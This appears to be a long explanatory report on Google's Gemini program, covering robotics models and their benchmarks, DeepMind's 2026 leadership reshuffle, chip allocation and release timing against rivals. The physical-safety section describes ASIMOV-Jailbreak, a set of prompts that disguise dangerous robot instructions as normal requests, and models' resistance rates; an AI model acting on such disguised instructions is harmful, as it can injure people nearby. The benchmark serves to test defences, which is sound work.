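Google introduced a technique called motion transfer with Gemini Robotics 1.5 and used it again in On-Device 2. Parada reports that On-Device 2 can adapt to a new two-armed robot in a few hours, typically with fewer than 200 examples.

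Google demonstrated this on three robots with very different shapes and sensors: one made by Dexmate, one made by Trossen and one built to the SO101 design. Parada's post is evidence that a new robot needs little data, but it gives no success rates for the three, so it isn't evidence that the robot then works reliably.

Google relies on other companies for most of this hardware. Its most important partner is Apptronik, which makes Apollo 2. Google's researchers already thanked Apptronik's team in *Gemini Robotics* (2025), their report on the first models. Parada also thanks Boston Dynamics and Agile Robots. Google uses a pair of Franka arms for work with simple two-fingered grippers.

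### How much better Gemini Robotics 2.5 is

Google announced its newest action model on 10 November 2026. In *Gemini Robotics 2.5*, Parada (2026) calls it the company's most capable. Google tested it on more than 200 tasks and reported success rates 30% to 100% higher than an earlier baseline model's, depending on the type of task. The robots also worked 20% to 30% faster. The table shows the individual results reported in 智东西's *谷歌端出最强机器人VLA！奔驰车间实测，干活成功率96%* (2026).

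| Task | Baseline | Gemini Robotics 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Pick up pastries with tongs | 5% | 100% |
| Close the lid of a black toolbox | 0% | 93% |
| Take down a hanging cup and put it on a table | 29% | 75% |
| Untie a ribbon bow | 0% | 70% |
| Hang up a cardigan | 0% | 62% |
| Sweep rubbish into a dustpan with a brush | 0% | 52% |
| Fold trousers | 0% | 40% |

These seven tasks are not typical of the 200. The overall gains are relative, so a 100% gain means the success rate doubled, such as from 40% to 80%. Every task in the table improved by more than that, with the smallest relative gain on the cup task, where the success rate rose to 2.6 times its old level.

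The table still shows progress on soft and awkward objects, which change shape when the robot touches them. But the model is far from useful at home, because the robot fails to fold trousers six times out of ten and so needs a person nearby.

Google used its general-purpose model Gemini 4 Argon to speed up this work. According to 智东西, Argon turned pictures of real places into simulated copies and generated thousands of practice runs in them. It also analyzed videos of failed attempts, suggested causes, and tested fixes in simulation and on real robots.

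### The Mercedes-Benz trial

Google's best evidence from outside the laboratory comes from a proof of concept with Apptronik and Mercedes-Benz on working production lines in Kecskemét, Hungary, and Sindelfingen, Germany. The job was kitting, which means gathering the parts for each car in the order the line needs them. The Apollo 2 robot had to pick metal brackets out of bulk bins and put them into the matching containers, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepMind发布Gemini Robotics 2.5* (2026). Gemini Robotics-ER kept track of the whole job, and Gemini Robotics 2.5 controlled the arms and hands. Google reported a success rate of 96%.

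Success meant getting the required part into the right container. But 凤凰网科技 points out that Google disclosed neither the number of attempts nor the robot's working time or the pace of the line. Each gap affects what the figure is worth:

- If the robot made 50 attempts and succeeded in 48, its true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 86% to 99%. With 1,000 attempts, the range would shrink to about 95% to 97%.
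- A robot that takes a minute per bracket is of little use on a line where a person needs five seconds, even if it never makes a mistake.
- The reports don't specify whether an attempt was one bracket or a whole container. If it was one bracket and a car needs ten, the robot would get all ten right only about 66% of the time (0.96¹⁰).

It is also unclear what happened after a failure. A robot that notices it has dropped a bracket and picks up another delays production by a few seconds, but one that puts the wrong bracket in a container could stop the line. A commenter quoted by 智东西 also said that the other 4% is what matters on an assembly line.

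The model needed additional training for this job. Jeff Cardenas, Apptronik's chief executive, said that performance improved markedly after a few weeks of post-training and dropped only slightly when the robot moved to the real line. The small drop is encouraging because robots often do worse outside the place where they trained. A few weeks of preparation is acceptable for a job that a factory repeats thousands of times, but not for each of a household's varied chores.

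### Can a general language model do the same job?

Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which general language models had to do ten different tasks with very little practice, almost the opposite of the Mercedes trial. Each model wrote and ran code to control a simulated Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head.

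For each task, the model first got five practice episodes. It was then tested on ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details, keeping only the notes and code it had written. For example, a model that had learned to play one melody on a toy piano had to play others. The success rules were strict. In the coffee task, at least 150 ml of water had to go through the filter, and the robot could spill no more than 5%. An episode that fell short earned partial credit.

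| Model | Score out of 100 | Full successes in 100 episodes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 71.0 | 61 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 57.5 | 43 |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | 53.7 | 41 |

Astra's 61 successes included all 30 episodes of playing the piano, adding numbers on an abacus and fitting a part onto a cart. On the other seven tasks, it succeeded in 31 of 70 episodes, or 44%. Every model could walk to a goal without knocking into packages. But across all the models, only five dishes ended up in the dishwasher rack in 90 episodes, and no model got any laundry into the washing machine.

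The 61% and Google's 96% don't show which approach is better, because one covers ten tasks in simulation and the other covers a single real task after weeks of preparation.

An October simulation test that included Gemini 4 Argon comes closer to a fair comparison. 新智元's *全球顶级角斗场RoboColiseum爆冷！Opus 5.5竟击败GPT6、Gemini 4* reports that four general models used the same control software on the same tasks. Claude Opus 5.5 came first with 76.3%, GPT-6 Astra second with 76.0%, and Argon last. However, Argon did very well at a long parcel-sorting task and handled disturbances better than GPT-6.1 Sol.

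All four general models beat specialized robot models at following instructions and understanding space, but lost to one of those specialized models, Paimon, at tasks such as opening doors and pouring. In one case, a general model recognized a cooking pot but gripped it too awkwardly to lift it. When the researchers added a hint to hold the handles, the robot lifted the pot with both hands.

The system was also slow. In one experiment, it took 32.5 minutes on average with all its aids switched on. Without feedback on how far each movement had missed its target, it took 58 minutes and its success rate fell from 90% to 80%.

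General models have improved since then. By late November, Astra 6.2 and Fable 5.2 held the top two places in an index of robot-control tests, ahead of every specialized model, according to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026). Playground, which sells robot evaluations, calculated that its measure of capabilities, the odds of beating an older robot model called π0, had grown more than ninefold in three months. On five benchmarks that Playground has followed since January 2025, the share of tasks that the best model completes at least 80% of the time rose from 25% to 43%.

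If this continues, Google's separate action models may become less necessary. For now they are still faster, and Playground also describes today's robots as slow. Google could also benefit from the trend because it builds general models, but it trailed its rivals in the one test that includes Argon.

### Physical safety

A mistake by a chatbot produces bad text, but a mistake by a robot can injure someone. The oldest protection is a limit on speed and force in the robot's own control software, below the AI model. It works no matter what movement the model asks for. The energy of a moving arm is

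$$E=\tfrac12 mv^2$$

so halving the speed *v* reduces the energy of a collision to a quarter. The controller can also cut power to a motor that meets unexpected resistance.

Even within such limits, a slow and gentle robot can still put a plastic bowl on a hot stove or hand a child a bottle of bleach. Google DeepMind developed the ASIMOV benchmark to test whether models recognize these dangers.

In July 2026, Google added ASIMOV-Agentic, which tests the planning model's decisions. According to Parada, the planner should refuse to pass on an unsafe action, predict whether a task is possible, and ask a person for help when it is unsure. Parada also reports that ER 2 is better at detecting people and can stop the robot when someone comes too close. If a model takes one second to process a scene, a person can walk 1.5 metres in that time, so a robot near people also needs simpler sensors that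 react faster.

Gemini Robotics 2.5 can adjust a robot's movement partway through to avoid a hazard. 智东西 reports that this raised the rate of safely completed tasks by 33% near obstacles and by 43% near people. Without the starting rates, it is hard to tell how safe the robot has become. If the 43% is a relative gain, it could mean a rise from 30% to 43% or from 60% to 86%.

In November, Google also released ASIMOV-Jailbreak, a set of several hundred prompts that disguise dangerous instructions as normal requests. Gemini 4 Argon resisted 99.5% of these attacks, and Gemini Robotics-ER 2 resisted 82%. 凤凰网科技 notes that the higher score belongs to Argon, not Gemini Robotics 2.5. Argon's score is also of little use for judging the Mercedes trial, where an ER model did the planning.

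The benchmark is open source, according to EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Releases Benchmark for Robotics Jailbreak Resistance* (2026), so other laboratories can run it on their own models. Attackers can also read it and write prompts that it doesn't contain.

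## Who runs the Gemini program, and how is it organized?

Koray Kavukcuoglu runs the Gemini program. He took charge of Google DeepMind in August 2026 and reports to Sundar Pichai, the chief executive of Google and its parent company, Alphabet. Google DeepMind builds the models, and other divisions put them into products such as Search, Android and Google's cloud services. Demis Hassabis, who had led Google DeepMind since 2023, now chairs it and no longer manages its daily work. The August announcement mostly formalized a shift in control that had been under way for more than a year. The three people who jointly led Gemini's technical work all left between June and August. Google expects the new arrangement to help it move faster, while some of its researchers fear that DeepMind is losing its independence.

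### Two laboratories, one program

Hassabis co-founded DeepMind in 2010 and kept running it from London after selling it to Google for about $650 million in 2014. Jeff Dean co-founded Google Brain in the United States in 2011 and led its research separately from DeepMind, according to a Reuters report republished by Euronext. When Google merged the two labs in 2023, Hassabis became head of the new unit and Dean became its chief scientist, according to The Verge's *Google’s big AI push will combine Brain and DeepMind into one team*.

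Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals, a DeepMind researcher, were Gemini's first technical leads. Noam Shazeer, who helped invent the transformer, joined them in August 2024. He had left Google in 2021 to found the chatbot company Character.AI, and Google licensed its technology as part of the deal that brought him back.

The contributor lists in Google's technical reports roughly show how the program grew. The Gemini 1.0 and 1.5 reports each name more than a thousand people, and the 2.5 report names more than three thousand. These lists are a poor measure of staff numbers because Google decides whom to credit and many contributors may have worked on Gemini only part of the time. Briefly's *DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is steering Google's AI* put the whole unit under Hassabis at more than 6,000 people.

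Two people told Reuters that Hassabis managed Gemini closely at first but passed that job to his deputies shortly after he got development under way in 2023.

### How control moved towards products

The Gemini app team at first belonged to Knowledge & Information, the division that runs Search and advertising, while the people who built the model worked in a different division. In October 2024, Pichai announced in *The AI opportunity* (2024) that the app team, led by Sissie Hsiao, would move into Google DeepMind. He expected this to get new models into the app faster and to make post-training more efficient. When the app team works in the same unit, the people who tune the model can find out sooner if many users are rephrasing the same kind of request because the first answer was useless.

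In April 2025, Josh Woodward replaced Hsiao as head of the app. He also ran Google Labs, which develops experimental products such as the research assistant NotebookLM.

Two months later, Pichai gave Kavukcuoglu, then DeepMind's chief technology officer, the additional post of chief AI architect for all of Google. Reuters' *Google names insider Kavukcuoglu to lead AI-powered product development* (2025) reported that the post was new and that he would report directly to Pichai, work to get models into products faster, and move from London to California. As chief technology officer, he still reported to Hassabis.

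Kavukcuoglu soon became more important to Gemini than Hassabis. Four people told Reuters that some DeepMind leaders lost influence in the following months, while Kavukcuoglu became central to setting the model's direction. Even before he moved, he had replaced Hassabis as the main contact for Google Cloud, which earns most of Google's direct revenue from AI.

### The engine room

Hassabis has called Google DeepMind the "engine room" of Google. The laboratory builds Gemini, and every other division uses it in its own products. He told Fortune early in 2026 that it had taken a year to a year and a half to get this way of working right, and that it depended on speed, focus and as little infighting as possible, according to 凤凰网科技.

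Gemini needs a lot of computing power in one place. Hassabis said on the podcast *20VC* that Google had caught up with its rivals partly by combining its AI resources, including its chips, according to *Google DeepMind started moving faster by acting like a startup*. If two laboratories each trained a large model, Google would have to pay for two training runs and split its best researchers between them. With a shared model, an improvement in reading charts can reach Search, the Gemini app and business customers without each division redeveloping it.

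Google DeepMind does not control all the products, however. The table shows how Google divides them.

| Products | Unit in charge |
|---|---|
| Gemini models, the Gemini app, the developer site AI Studio, the coding tool Antigravity | Google DeepMind |
| Search and advertising | Knowledge & Information |
| NotebookLM, the video tool Flow | Google Labs |
| Gemini Enterprise, Google's platform for business agents, Workspace | Google Cloud |
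| Android, Pixel phones, home devices | Platforms & Devices |

凤凰网科技 suggests that this split may help explain why Google fell behind in coding. Developers can improve a coding agent when they see where it fails in real companies' software. At Google, much of that information goes to Cloud, which has the business customers, while DeepMind builds the model and Antigravity. Model and product development are closer together at OpenAI and Anthropic. The argument is plausible but incomplete, because DeepMind also gets feedback from Google's own engineers and from programmers who use AI Studio and Antigravity.

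### Reach

Building Gemini into Google's products gives it an enormous audience. The Gemini app had more than 950 million monthly users by August 2026, according to *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026). It had 650 million in October 2025. For most of the time between, Google's models trailed those of OpenAI and Anthropic, so many people evidently choose a chatbot for reasons other than benchmark scores, such as price or already having it on their phone.

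Gemini also reaches people through Apple's products. In January 2026, Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement for Apple to base its next generation of AI models on Gemini, including those for a more personal version of its assistant, Siri. The agreement gave Google access to the iPhone, which competes with Google's Android phones. The Gemini app's user figures exclude people who use Gemini only through Siri.

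Google's reach also makes it less dependent on having the best model. On an earnings call in July, an analyst asked Pichai what protected Google in the competition over models. He answered that customers usually buy a complete solution, and the model is only one part of it. Google also offers them other companies' models, 凤凰网科技 reported.

### Who gets the chips

Google designs its own AI chips, called Tensor Processing Units (TPUs), but does not have enough of them. DeepMind needs them to train new models and run experiments. Search and the Gemini app need them to answer users, and Google Cloud rents them to customers, including Anthropic, whose models compete with Gemini.

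It is easier to justify renting out a chip than using it for research. Suppose a customer offers to rent 10,000 chips for a year at $2 an hour each, a price invented for this example. Google Cloud can count on about $175 million:

$$10{,}000\times 8{,}760\ \text{hours}\times \$2\approx\$175\ \text{million}$$

If DeepMind gets the chips instead, it may find an improvement that benefits every Google product, or it may spend the year on ideas that don't work. Nobody can know which when setting the budget. DeepMind's success adds to the problem, since each new user of a Gemini product takes up computing power that could have gone into building the next model.

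In December 2025, Google set up a committee to settle these disputes, according to a report by The Information that 凤凰网科技 cites. The committee brought together the heads of Cloud, DeepMind, and Search and advertising with Google's chief financial officer. Inside DeepMind, researchers had to spend most of their time on one main project, which received a share of the chips. A team that used up its share might borrow chips from another team and return the favour later, for example by helping to fix bugs.

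Two people told Reuters that a chip shortage and disagreements among Gemini's many project leaders had left too few chips for areas that later proved critical, such as coding. When chips are scarce, a program with many leaders may find it hard to take them away from any one leader.

凤凰网科技 also describes an imbalance between the two divisions. Google Cloud can rent chips to Gemini's competitors, but DeepMind can't freely sell Gemini through competing clouds. Among the large North American cloud companies, only Oracle offers the Gemini models directly, while Anthropic sells its models through several clouds. Reuters reported that senior people at Google Cloud expect Kavukcuoglu's promotion to ease the tension over chips.

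### The reshuffle of August 2026

Google announced its new leadership on 5 August 2026, when Gemini 3.5 Pro was already two months late. The table includes two people who left in June.

| Person | Earlier role | New role |
|---|---|---|
| Demis Hassabis | Chief executive of Google DeepMind | Chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet |
| Koray Kavukcuoglu | Chief technology officer of Google DeepMind and Google's chief AI architect | Senior vice president in charge of Google DeepMind, and still chief AI architect |
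| Jeff Dean | Chief scientist, first technical co-lead of Gemini with Vinyals | Co-founder of Discovery Loop |
| Oriol Vinyals | Technical co-lead of Gemini | Co-founder of Discovery Loop |
| Sanjay Ghemawat | Google Senior Fellow | Co-founder of Discovery Loop |
| Quoc Le | Google AI researcher | Co-founder of Discovery Loop |
| Noam Shazeer | Technical co-lead of Gemini | OpenAI (June) |
| John Jumper | Co-inventor of AlphaFold | Anthropic (June) |

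Kavukcuoglu now oversees Gemini's development, frontier research, the Gemini app and the teams that serve outside programmers, according to Pichai and Hassabis. A Google spokesperson told Reuters that he has the final say on major decisions for DeepMind. Hassabis still advises him, works from London and leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company.

Discovery Loop is a public benefit corporation, a company whose legal purposes include a public good as well as profit. It aims to automate research in machine learning, science and engineering. *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Alphabet is a founding investor and will supply it with cloud computing. Dean told The New York Times that a team outside a public company could make decisions that were not purely in the company's financial interest.

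9to5Google's *Demis Hassabis no longer DeepMind CEO to focus on new AGI role* (2026) confirmed that Vinyals was leaving with Dean, so Google lost all three of Gemini's technical co-leads in one summer. According to Axios' *Google's AI leadership shuffle* (2026), Google announced Hassabis's move and Dean's departure on the same day but said they were unconnected. Alphabet's shares fell 4% to 5%.

Most staff learned of the changes when the public did. Kavukcuoglu and Hassabis held a meeting for the whole unit the next day and told staff that their daily work would stay the same, Reuters reported. They also announced that several nontechnical teams would move from DeepMind into the main company.

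Employees told Nolan that people left that summer because competitors were offering a lot of money and some engineers wanted shares in a private AI company before it went public. Google had responded with large bonuses for some of the people it wanted to keep. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time because the laboratory always seemed to be catching up, and warned that people burn out.

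### Why Hassabis stepped back

In his message to staff, Hassabis wrote that artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches people at most intellectual work, was "close at hand". He wanted time to influence what came next instead of running a large organization. Pichai wrote that the two of them had long been discussing such a role.

Other accounts emphasize disagreements about business. 鲍, in *诺贝尔奖得主让位，联合创始人布林复出*, relays a Financial Times report that Google's senior executives were increasingly frustrated by how little attention Hassabis paid to commercial needs. One example was AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins and won him a share of the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. He made it available for free, so Google earned almost nothing from a large investment. A person close to Google disputed that there was any tension and pointed out that Hassabis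 had led the first release of Gemini. The Verge's *The messy politics behind Google’s big AI shakeup* also mentions his preference for long-term research over releasing products.

*Google moved its AI power to California. Kavukcuoglu now holds it* (Constantin, 2026) also describes two competing accounts of his decision. Both could be true, since he may be happy to give up product deadlines because he finds AGI more interesting, and the company may be happy to let him.

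*What Google's AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession* argued that the August change didn't mean much because Kavukcuoglu was already running DeepMind day to day. For Gemini, the evidence mostly supports this. Five people told Reuters that he had taken over model development more than a year earlier. But the change also removed the one executive between him and Pichai, someone with enough standing to defend research that didn't serve Gemini.

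### Sergey Brin's influence

Google co-founder Sergey Brin holds no executive title, but he has influenced Gemini since he returned to regular work at the company in response to ChatGPT. Kavukcuoglu has the desk next to Brin's in California, according to 鲍, and one of Reuters' sources said Brin backed him.

At the town hall in April 2026, Brin urged DeepMind to move faster. He has also told important AI staff to commit themselves fully to Gemini. According to Reuters, he has used his position as co-founder to steer resources towards recursive self-improvement. Google declined to answer Reuters' questions about his recent involvement.

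Brin can therefore change the program's priorities even though he is outside its reporting lines. This can help when divisions compete for the same chips, because few managers will want to refuse a founder. The arrangement also makes it harder to tell who is responsible when a decision goes wrong.

Some staff clearly liked having Brin around. One DeepMind engineer told Nolan that he was "incredibly hands-on", but that they had never seen Hassabis walk around the Gemini area of the office. Google replied that Hassabis was often in the London office, where he is based, and regularly visited California.

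### Focus or independence

Pichai justified the new structure in his memo by writing that Google had to "accelerate all this work and stay focused on the AI frontier". A person familiar with the matter told Axios that Kavukcuoglu had been more formally involved in recent releases than Hassabis and was good at handling Google's internal politics. Dan Shipper, the head of the AI subscription company Every, wrote that Google had to catch up on coding to be competitive, but that Hassabis cared more about other research directions, such as models that simulate the world.

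Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that power was moving from London to Google's headquarters and that the lab was losing some independence. One called the change a small step in a longstanding trend. Some employees pointed out to Axios that Hassabis had been a chief executive, while Kavukcuoglu is only a senior vice president. Google rejected this account and told Nolan that DeepMind would keep separate leadership and its freedom to choose research.

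What happens to research outside the main program matters more than the title. Three people told Reuters that staff under some of the leaders who left had been unusually free to work on projects unrelated to training Gemini. Google did not immediately explain what would happen to those teams. 凤凰网科技 warns that a laboratory under pressure to release models often may concentrate on raising test scores, which is easier to plan than coming up with new ideas. The transformer, for example, came out of Google research long before companies were selling chatbots built on it.

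Two former Google employees were even more pessimistic in August. Peter J. Liu, a former researcher, predicted that more talented people would leave, and Rohan Anil, a former distinguished engineer, wrote that it was "so over" for Google.

Carbon's results in October make Anil's verdict look premature. Kavukcuoglu's promotion probably contributed little to them, though, because Hassabis was already praising progress on Gemini 4 in his August memo. The mathematical proof that Gemini agents produced in December suggests that ambitious research also continues. But that work used Gemini, and research unrelated to Gemini is a better test of the engineers' fear. A few months is too short a time to judge it.

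Kavukcuoglu is also unlikely to dismantle DeepMind, where he has worked for 13 years. He started its deep learning team and led work on DQN, which learned to play Atari games, and WaveNet, which generates speech.

### Who decides how Gemini is used

Some staff are more concerned about Google's choice of customers than about research. In April 2026, Google agreed to let the US Department of Defense use Gemini on classified networks for any lawful government purpose. More than 580 employees, including senior DeepMind researchers, signed an open letter asking Pichai to reconsider. Nolan reported that they cited autonomous weapons and mass surveillance.

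OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon signed similar agreements. Anthropic refused to drop its restrictions on those two uses, and the Pentagon designated it a supply-chain risk and ordered the military to stop using its products. So Google's managers had reason to think refusing would hurt the company.

Alex Turner, who had worked on AI safety at DeepMind for more than two years, resigned in June over the agreement. He had spent months arguing against it internally and tried to win Dean's support. Andreas Kirsch, a research scientist at DeepMind, publicly called the contract's restrictions "meaningless weasel words".

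In May, a group of DeepMind staff in London began campaigning for union recognition, the first formal attempt at a frontier AI laboratory. Their grievance began in February 2025, when Google removed from its published principles a promise not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violates international norms. Google declined to recognize the union voluntarily and offered talks through ACAS, Britain's conciliation service. By August, the two sides disagreed about which employees the union would represent.

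## How often does Google release Gemini models, compared with its rivals?

Google released flagship models about as often as OpenAI in 2024 and 2025, then fell behind. From January to mid-August 2026 it released one, while OpenAI and Anthropic released four each. Gemini 4 Argon reached its first outside users 223 days after Gemini 3.1 Pro was released. Google has since sped up, and Carbon followed Argon after 28 days. Up to August 2026, Google had held first place on Epoch AI's capability index twice, for about three weeks each time, and at one point its best model had been eight months behind the leader's.

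### Flagship releases since Gemini 1.0

This section counts only flagships, meaning large models with a new name or number that scored higher on Epoch AI's index than the same company's earlier large models. That excludes Flash and other small models, updates under an existing name, and editions such as GPT-5.5 Pro, which use extra computation on each answer. A model's release date is the first day people outside the company could use it, even as a preview. For Gemini 1.0 Ultra, which Epoch AI does not score, it is the day of the public release.

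Most of Google's release dates come from its own announcements. The date for Gemini 2.0 Pro and all the rivals' dates come from Epoch AI, whose list ends on 13 August 2026. Epoch AI's dates may be a few days off. For example, it dates Gemini 2.5 Pro to 31 March 2025, six days after Google released it. Gaps between releases are given in days.

| Google | Gap | OpenAI | Gap | Anthropic | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
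| 1.0 Ultra, 8 Feb 2024 | | GPT-4o, 13 May 2024 | | Claude 3 Opus, 29 Feb 2024 | |
| 1.5 Pro, 15 Feb 2024 | 7 | o1-preview, 12 Sep 2024 | 122 | Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 20 Jun 2024 | 112 |
| 2.0 Pro, 5 Feb 2025 | 356 | o3, 16 Apr 2025 | 216 | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 24 Feb 2025 | 249 |
| 2.5 Pro, 25 Mar 2025 | 48 | GPT-5, 7 Aug 2025 | 113 | Claude Opus 4, 22 May 2025 | 87 |
| 3 Pro, 18 Nov 2025 | 238 | GPT-5.2, 11 Dec 2025 | 126 | Claude Opus 4.1, 5 Aug 2025 | 75 |
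| 3.1 Pro, 19 Feb 2026 | 93 | GPT-5.3 Codex, 5 Feb 2026 | 56 | Claude Sonnet 4.5, 29 Sep 2025 | 55 |
| 4 Argon, 30 Sep 2026 | 223 | GPT-5.4, 5 Mar 2026 | 28 | Claude Opus 4.5, 24 Nov 2025 | 56 |
| 4 Carbon, 28 Oct 2026 | 28 | GPT-5.5, 23 Apr 2026 | 49 | Claude Opus 4.6, 5 Feb 2026 | 73 |
| | | GPT-5.6 Sol, 9 Jul 2026 | 77 | Claude Opus 4.7, 16 Apr 2026 | 70 |
| | | | | Claude Opus 4.8, 28 May 2026 | 42 |
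| | | | | Claude Fable 5, 9 Jun 2026 | 12 |

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic each released two flagship models in 2024. In 2025, Google and OpenAI each released three, and Anthropic released five. The average gap between releases in the table is 142 days for Google, 98 for OpenAI and 83 for Anthropic. Google's gaps range from a week to almost a year, so its average is of little use for predicting when its next flagship will come out.

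Epoch AI's list ends before the release of Argon and Carbon. They count here because Google presented each as its new frontier model, and *Gemini 4 Carbon* (Kavukcuoglu, 2026) called Carbon the company's strongest. OpenAI and Anthropic have also released more models since August.

The rule somewhat undercounts the rivals' flagships. It leaves out GPT-4.5, GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 5 because each scored lower than an earlier model from the same company. Counting them would give OpenAI five flagships in 2025 and Anthropic five in the first part of 2026. The rule also leaves out Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, because Epoch AI's list has no score for it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that Anthropic's partners were already using that model when the company announced its abilities in April.

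### How long was Google's gap in 2026?

The gap before Argon was anywhere from 11 weeks to 16 months, depending on the rule.

| What counts as a release | From | To | Days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any general Gemini model, including small ones | 3.1 Flash-Lite, 3 Mar 2026 | 3.5 Flash, 19 May 2026 | 77 |
| Any model that set a new Google record on Epoch AI's index | 3.1 Pro, 19 Feb 2026 | 3.7 Flash, 13 Aug 2026 | 175 |
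| A flagship, from first outside access | 3.1 Pro, 19 Feb 2026 | Argon, 30 Sep 2026 | 223 |
| A flagship, from public access | 3.1 Pro, 19 Feb 2026 | Argon, 13 Oct 2026 | 236 |
| The first flagship of a new whole-number generation | 3 Pro, 18 Nov 2025 | Argon, 30 Sep 2026 | 316 |
| A flagship with full commercial support | 2.5 Pro, 17 Jun 2025 | Argon, 13 Oct 2026 | 483 |

The 77-day gap was the longest between any two general Gemini models in that period. Google still released a new cheap model every few weeks that summer.

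The record-based rule is the best measure of technical progress. Gemini 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash both scored slightly below 3.1 Pro on the index, so for almost six months Google released nothing better overall than the model it had in February. That gap is shorter than the 223 days without a flagship release, but still long compared with OpenAI and Anthropic, which usually took less than 80 days to replace their flagships that year.

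A bank that avoids preview models would care most about the last row. The 483-day figure is correct only if 3.1 Pro, which was still in preview in July, stayed in preview until October.

Even the date of first access is open to dispute, because the partners and the public got slightly different products. Vetted cybersecurity defenders received a version of Argon without its cyber guardrails, according to a Reuters report quoted in Slashdot's *Google Launches Flagship AI Model Gemini 4 Argon* (2026).

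### Previews that come early and models that leave early

Google has often released a Pro model as an experiment or preview and given it full support months later, or not at all.

| Model | First outside access | General availability | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 Pro | 25 Mar 2025 | 17 Jun 2025 | 84 days |
| 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | Never | None |
| 3.1 Flash-Lite | 3 Mar 2026 | 7 May 2026 | 65 days |
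| 3.5 Flash | 19 May 2026 | 19 May 2026 | 0 days |
| 4 Carbon | 28 Oct 2026 | 10 Nov 2026 | 13 days |

Google shut down the 3 Pro preview on 9 March 2026, after 111 days, and redirected its requests to the 3.1 Pro preview, according to the changelog copied by Tech Dev Notes. The two previews had overlapped for 18 days, which gave programmers that long to test applications tuned to 3 Pro on its successor.

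OpenAI has also released an early preview, o1-preview, which came out 96 days before Epoch AI's date for the full o1. But Google's habit of releasing previews makes its releases look earlier than they would if only finished versions counted, since Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3 Pro both took first place while still in preview.

The lag was much shorter for Gemini 4, but full support no longer guarantees that a model will stay available for long. On 1 December, Google announced that it was retiring Argon and that requests for it would go to Carbon from 15 December, according to Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*. That is 63 days after Argon became public. *Google rolls out Gemini 4 Carbon to AI Ultra subscribers* (Keverenge, 2026) reported on 11 November that Google still recommended Argon for most coding and knowledge work. The two models cost the same per token, but Carbon can think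 for longer, so the same request may take longer and cost more.

Gemini 2.5 Pro lasted much longer. Google retired it on 1 December 2026, 532 days after it became stable, and now redirects requests for it to 3.8 Flash. Programs written for 2.5 Pro may need changes, for example because 3.8 Flash uses thinking levels instead of a thinking budget.

### Version numbers and Flash models

A new version number is a poor guide to how much a model has improved. Google updated 1.5 Pro between May and September 2024 without renumbering it, and its score on Epoch AI's index rose from 127.2 to 132.7. By contrast, 3.1 Pro scored only 1.6 points higher than 3 Pro. Google also released three versions of 2.5 Pro within 11 weeks, which scored 144.6, 143.0 and 145.8, though the dip is well within the margin of error. Anthropic likewise kept the name Claude 3.5 Sonnet for an October 2024 update that scored 4.3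 points higher.

Counting only Pro models also misses some of Google's progress. Gemini 2.0 Flash came out 56 days before 2.0 Pro. Google released an updated Flash on the same day as 2.0 Pro, and the two scored almost the same. In 2026, Google released 3.5 Flash but not 3.5 Pro. By August, Google's highest-scoring public model was 3.7 Flash, at 157.1, compared with 154.6 for 3.1 Pro.

### Time ahead of or behind the frontier

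On Epoch AI's index, which combines many benchmarks, Claude 3.5 Sonnet has 130 points and GPT-5 has 150. Since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, or one point every 26 days.

A gap in points can also be turned into days by asking when a rival first reached the score that Google has now. If *G(t)* is Google's best score on day *t*, and *R(s)* the best score of any rival by day *s*, the lag is

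$$\text{lag}(t)=t-\min\{s: R(s)\ge G(t)\}$$

Google is ahead if no rival has reached its best score. Until it released 3.7 Flash on 13 August 2026, Google's best score was 154.6, from 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.2 Pro had reached 155.1 on 11 December 2025, so Google was 245 days behind by the day of the release. The new model cut the lag to 161 days, because the first rival to reach its score was GPT-5.4 Pro, in March 2026.

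The table shows Google's best model on the index over time, starting in May 2024. The last column gives each model's position on the day its successor appeared. The ranking includes all versions of models, even expensive ones such as GPT-5.2 Pro.

| Google's best model | Released | Position at release | Position when replaced |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 Pro, May version | 14 May 2024 | 35 days behind | 168 days behind |
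| 1.5 Pro, September version | 24 Sep 2024 | 12 days behind | 90 days behind |
| 2.0 Flash, then 2.0 Flash Thinking | 11 Dec 2024 | 90 days behind | 194 days behind |
| 2.5 Pro, March version | 25 Mar 2025 | Ahead, for 22 days | 50 days behind |
| 2.5 Pro, June version | 5 Jun 2025 | 50 days behind | 216 days behind |
| 3 Pro | 18 Nov 2025 | Ahead, for 23 days | 70 days behind |
| 3.1 Pro | 19 Feb 2026 | 70 days behind | 245 days behind |
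| 3.7 Flash | 13 Aug 2026 | 161 days behind | |

Google was ahead for 45 of these 821 days. Its two leads were also the shortest on the list since Gemini began. Epoch AI found that GPT-4 led for about a year and o1 for just over three months.

Google released fewer flagship models than OpenAI but progressed almost as much, because its models improved in larger jumps. Between May 2024 and August 2026, its best score rose by 30 points, compared with 33 for OpenAI and 36 for Anthropic. Its position relative to them at any time depended heavily on how recently it had made a jump.

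These lags are less precise than they look. Epoch AI's 90% intervals for 3 Pro (151.3 to 155.1) and GPT-5.2 Pro (153.0 to 157.2) overlap, so GPT-5.2 Pro may not have been better. Small differences in score can also shift a lag by months. If GPT-5.2 Pro and the other expensive editions are excluded, 3.1 Pro was only 14 days behind at release and 189 days behind by August.

The number of times Google has led also depends on the index. Epoch AI ranked 3.1 Pro third when it came out, while Artificial Analysis ranked it first, as *Gemini Takes the Lead* reported. Counting by the Artificial Analysis index would therefore give Google a third period in the lead, in February 2026, and a fourth, with Carbon, in October.

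### Models that outsiders can't see

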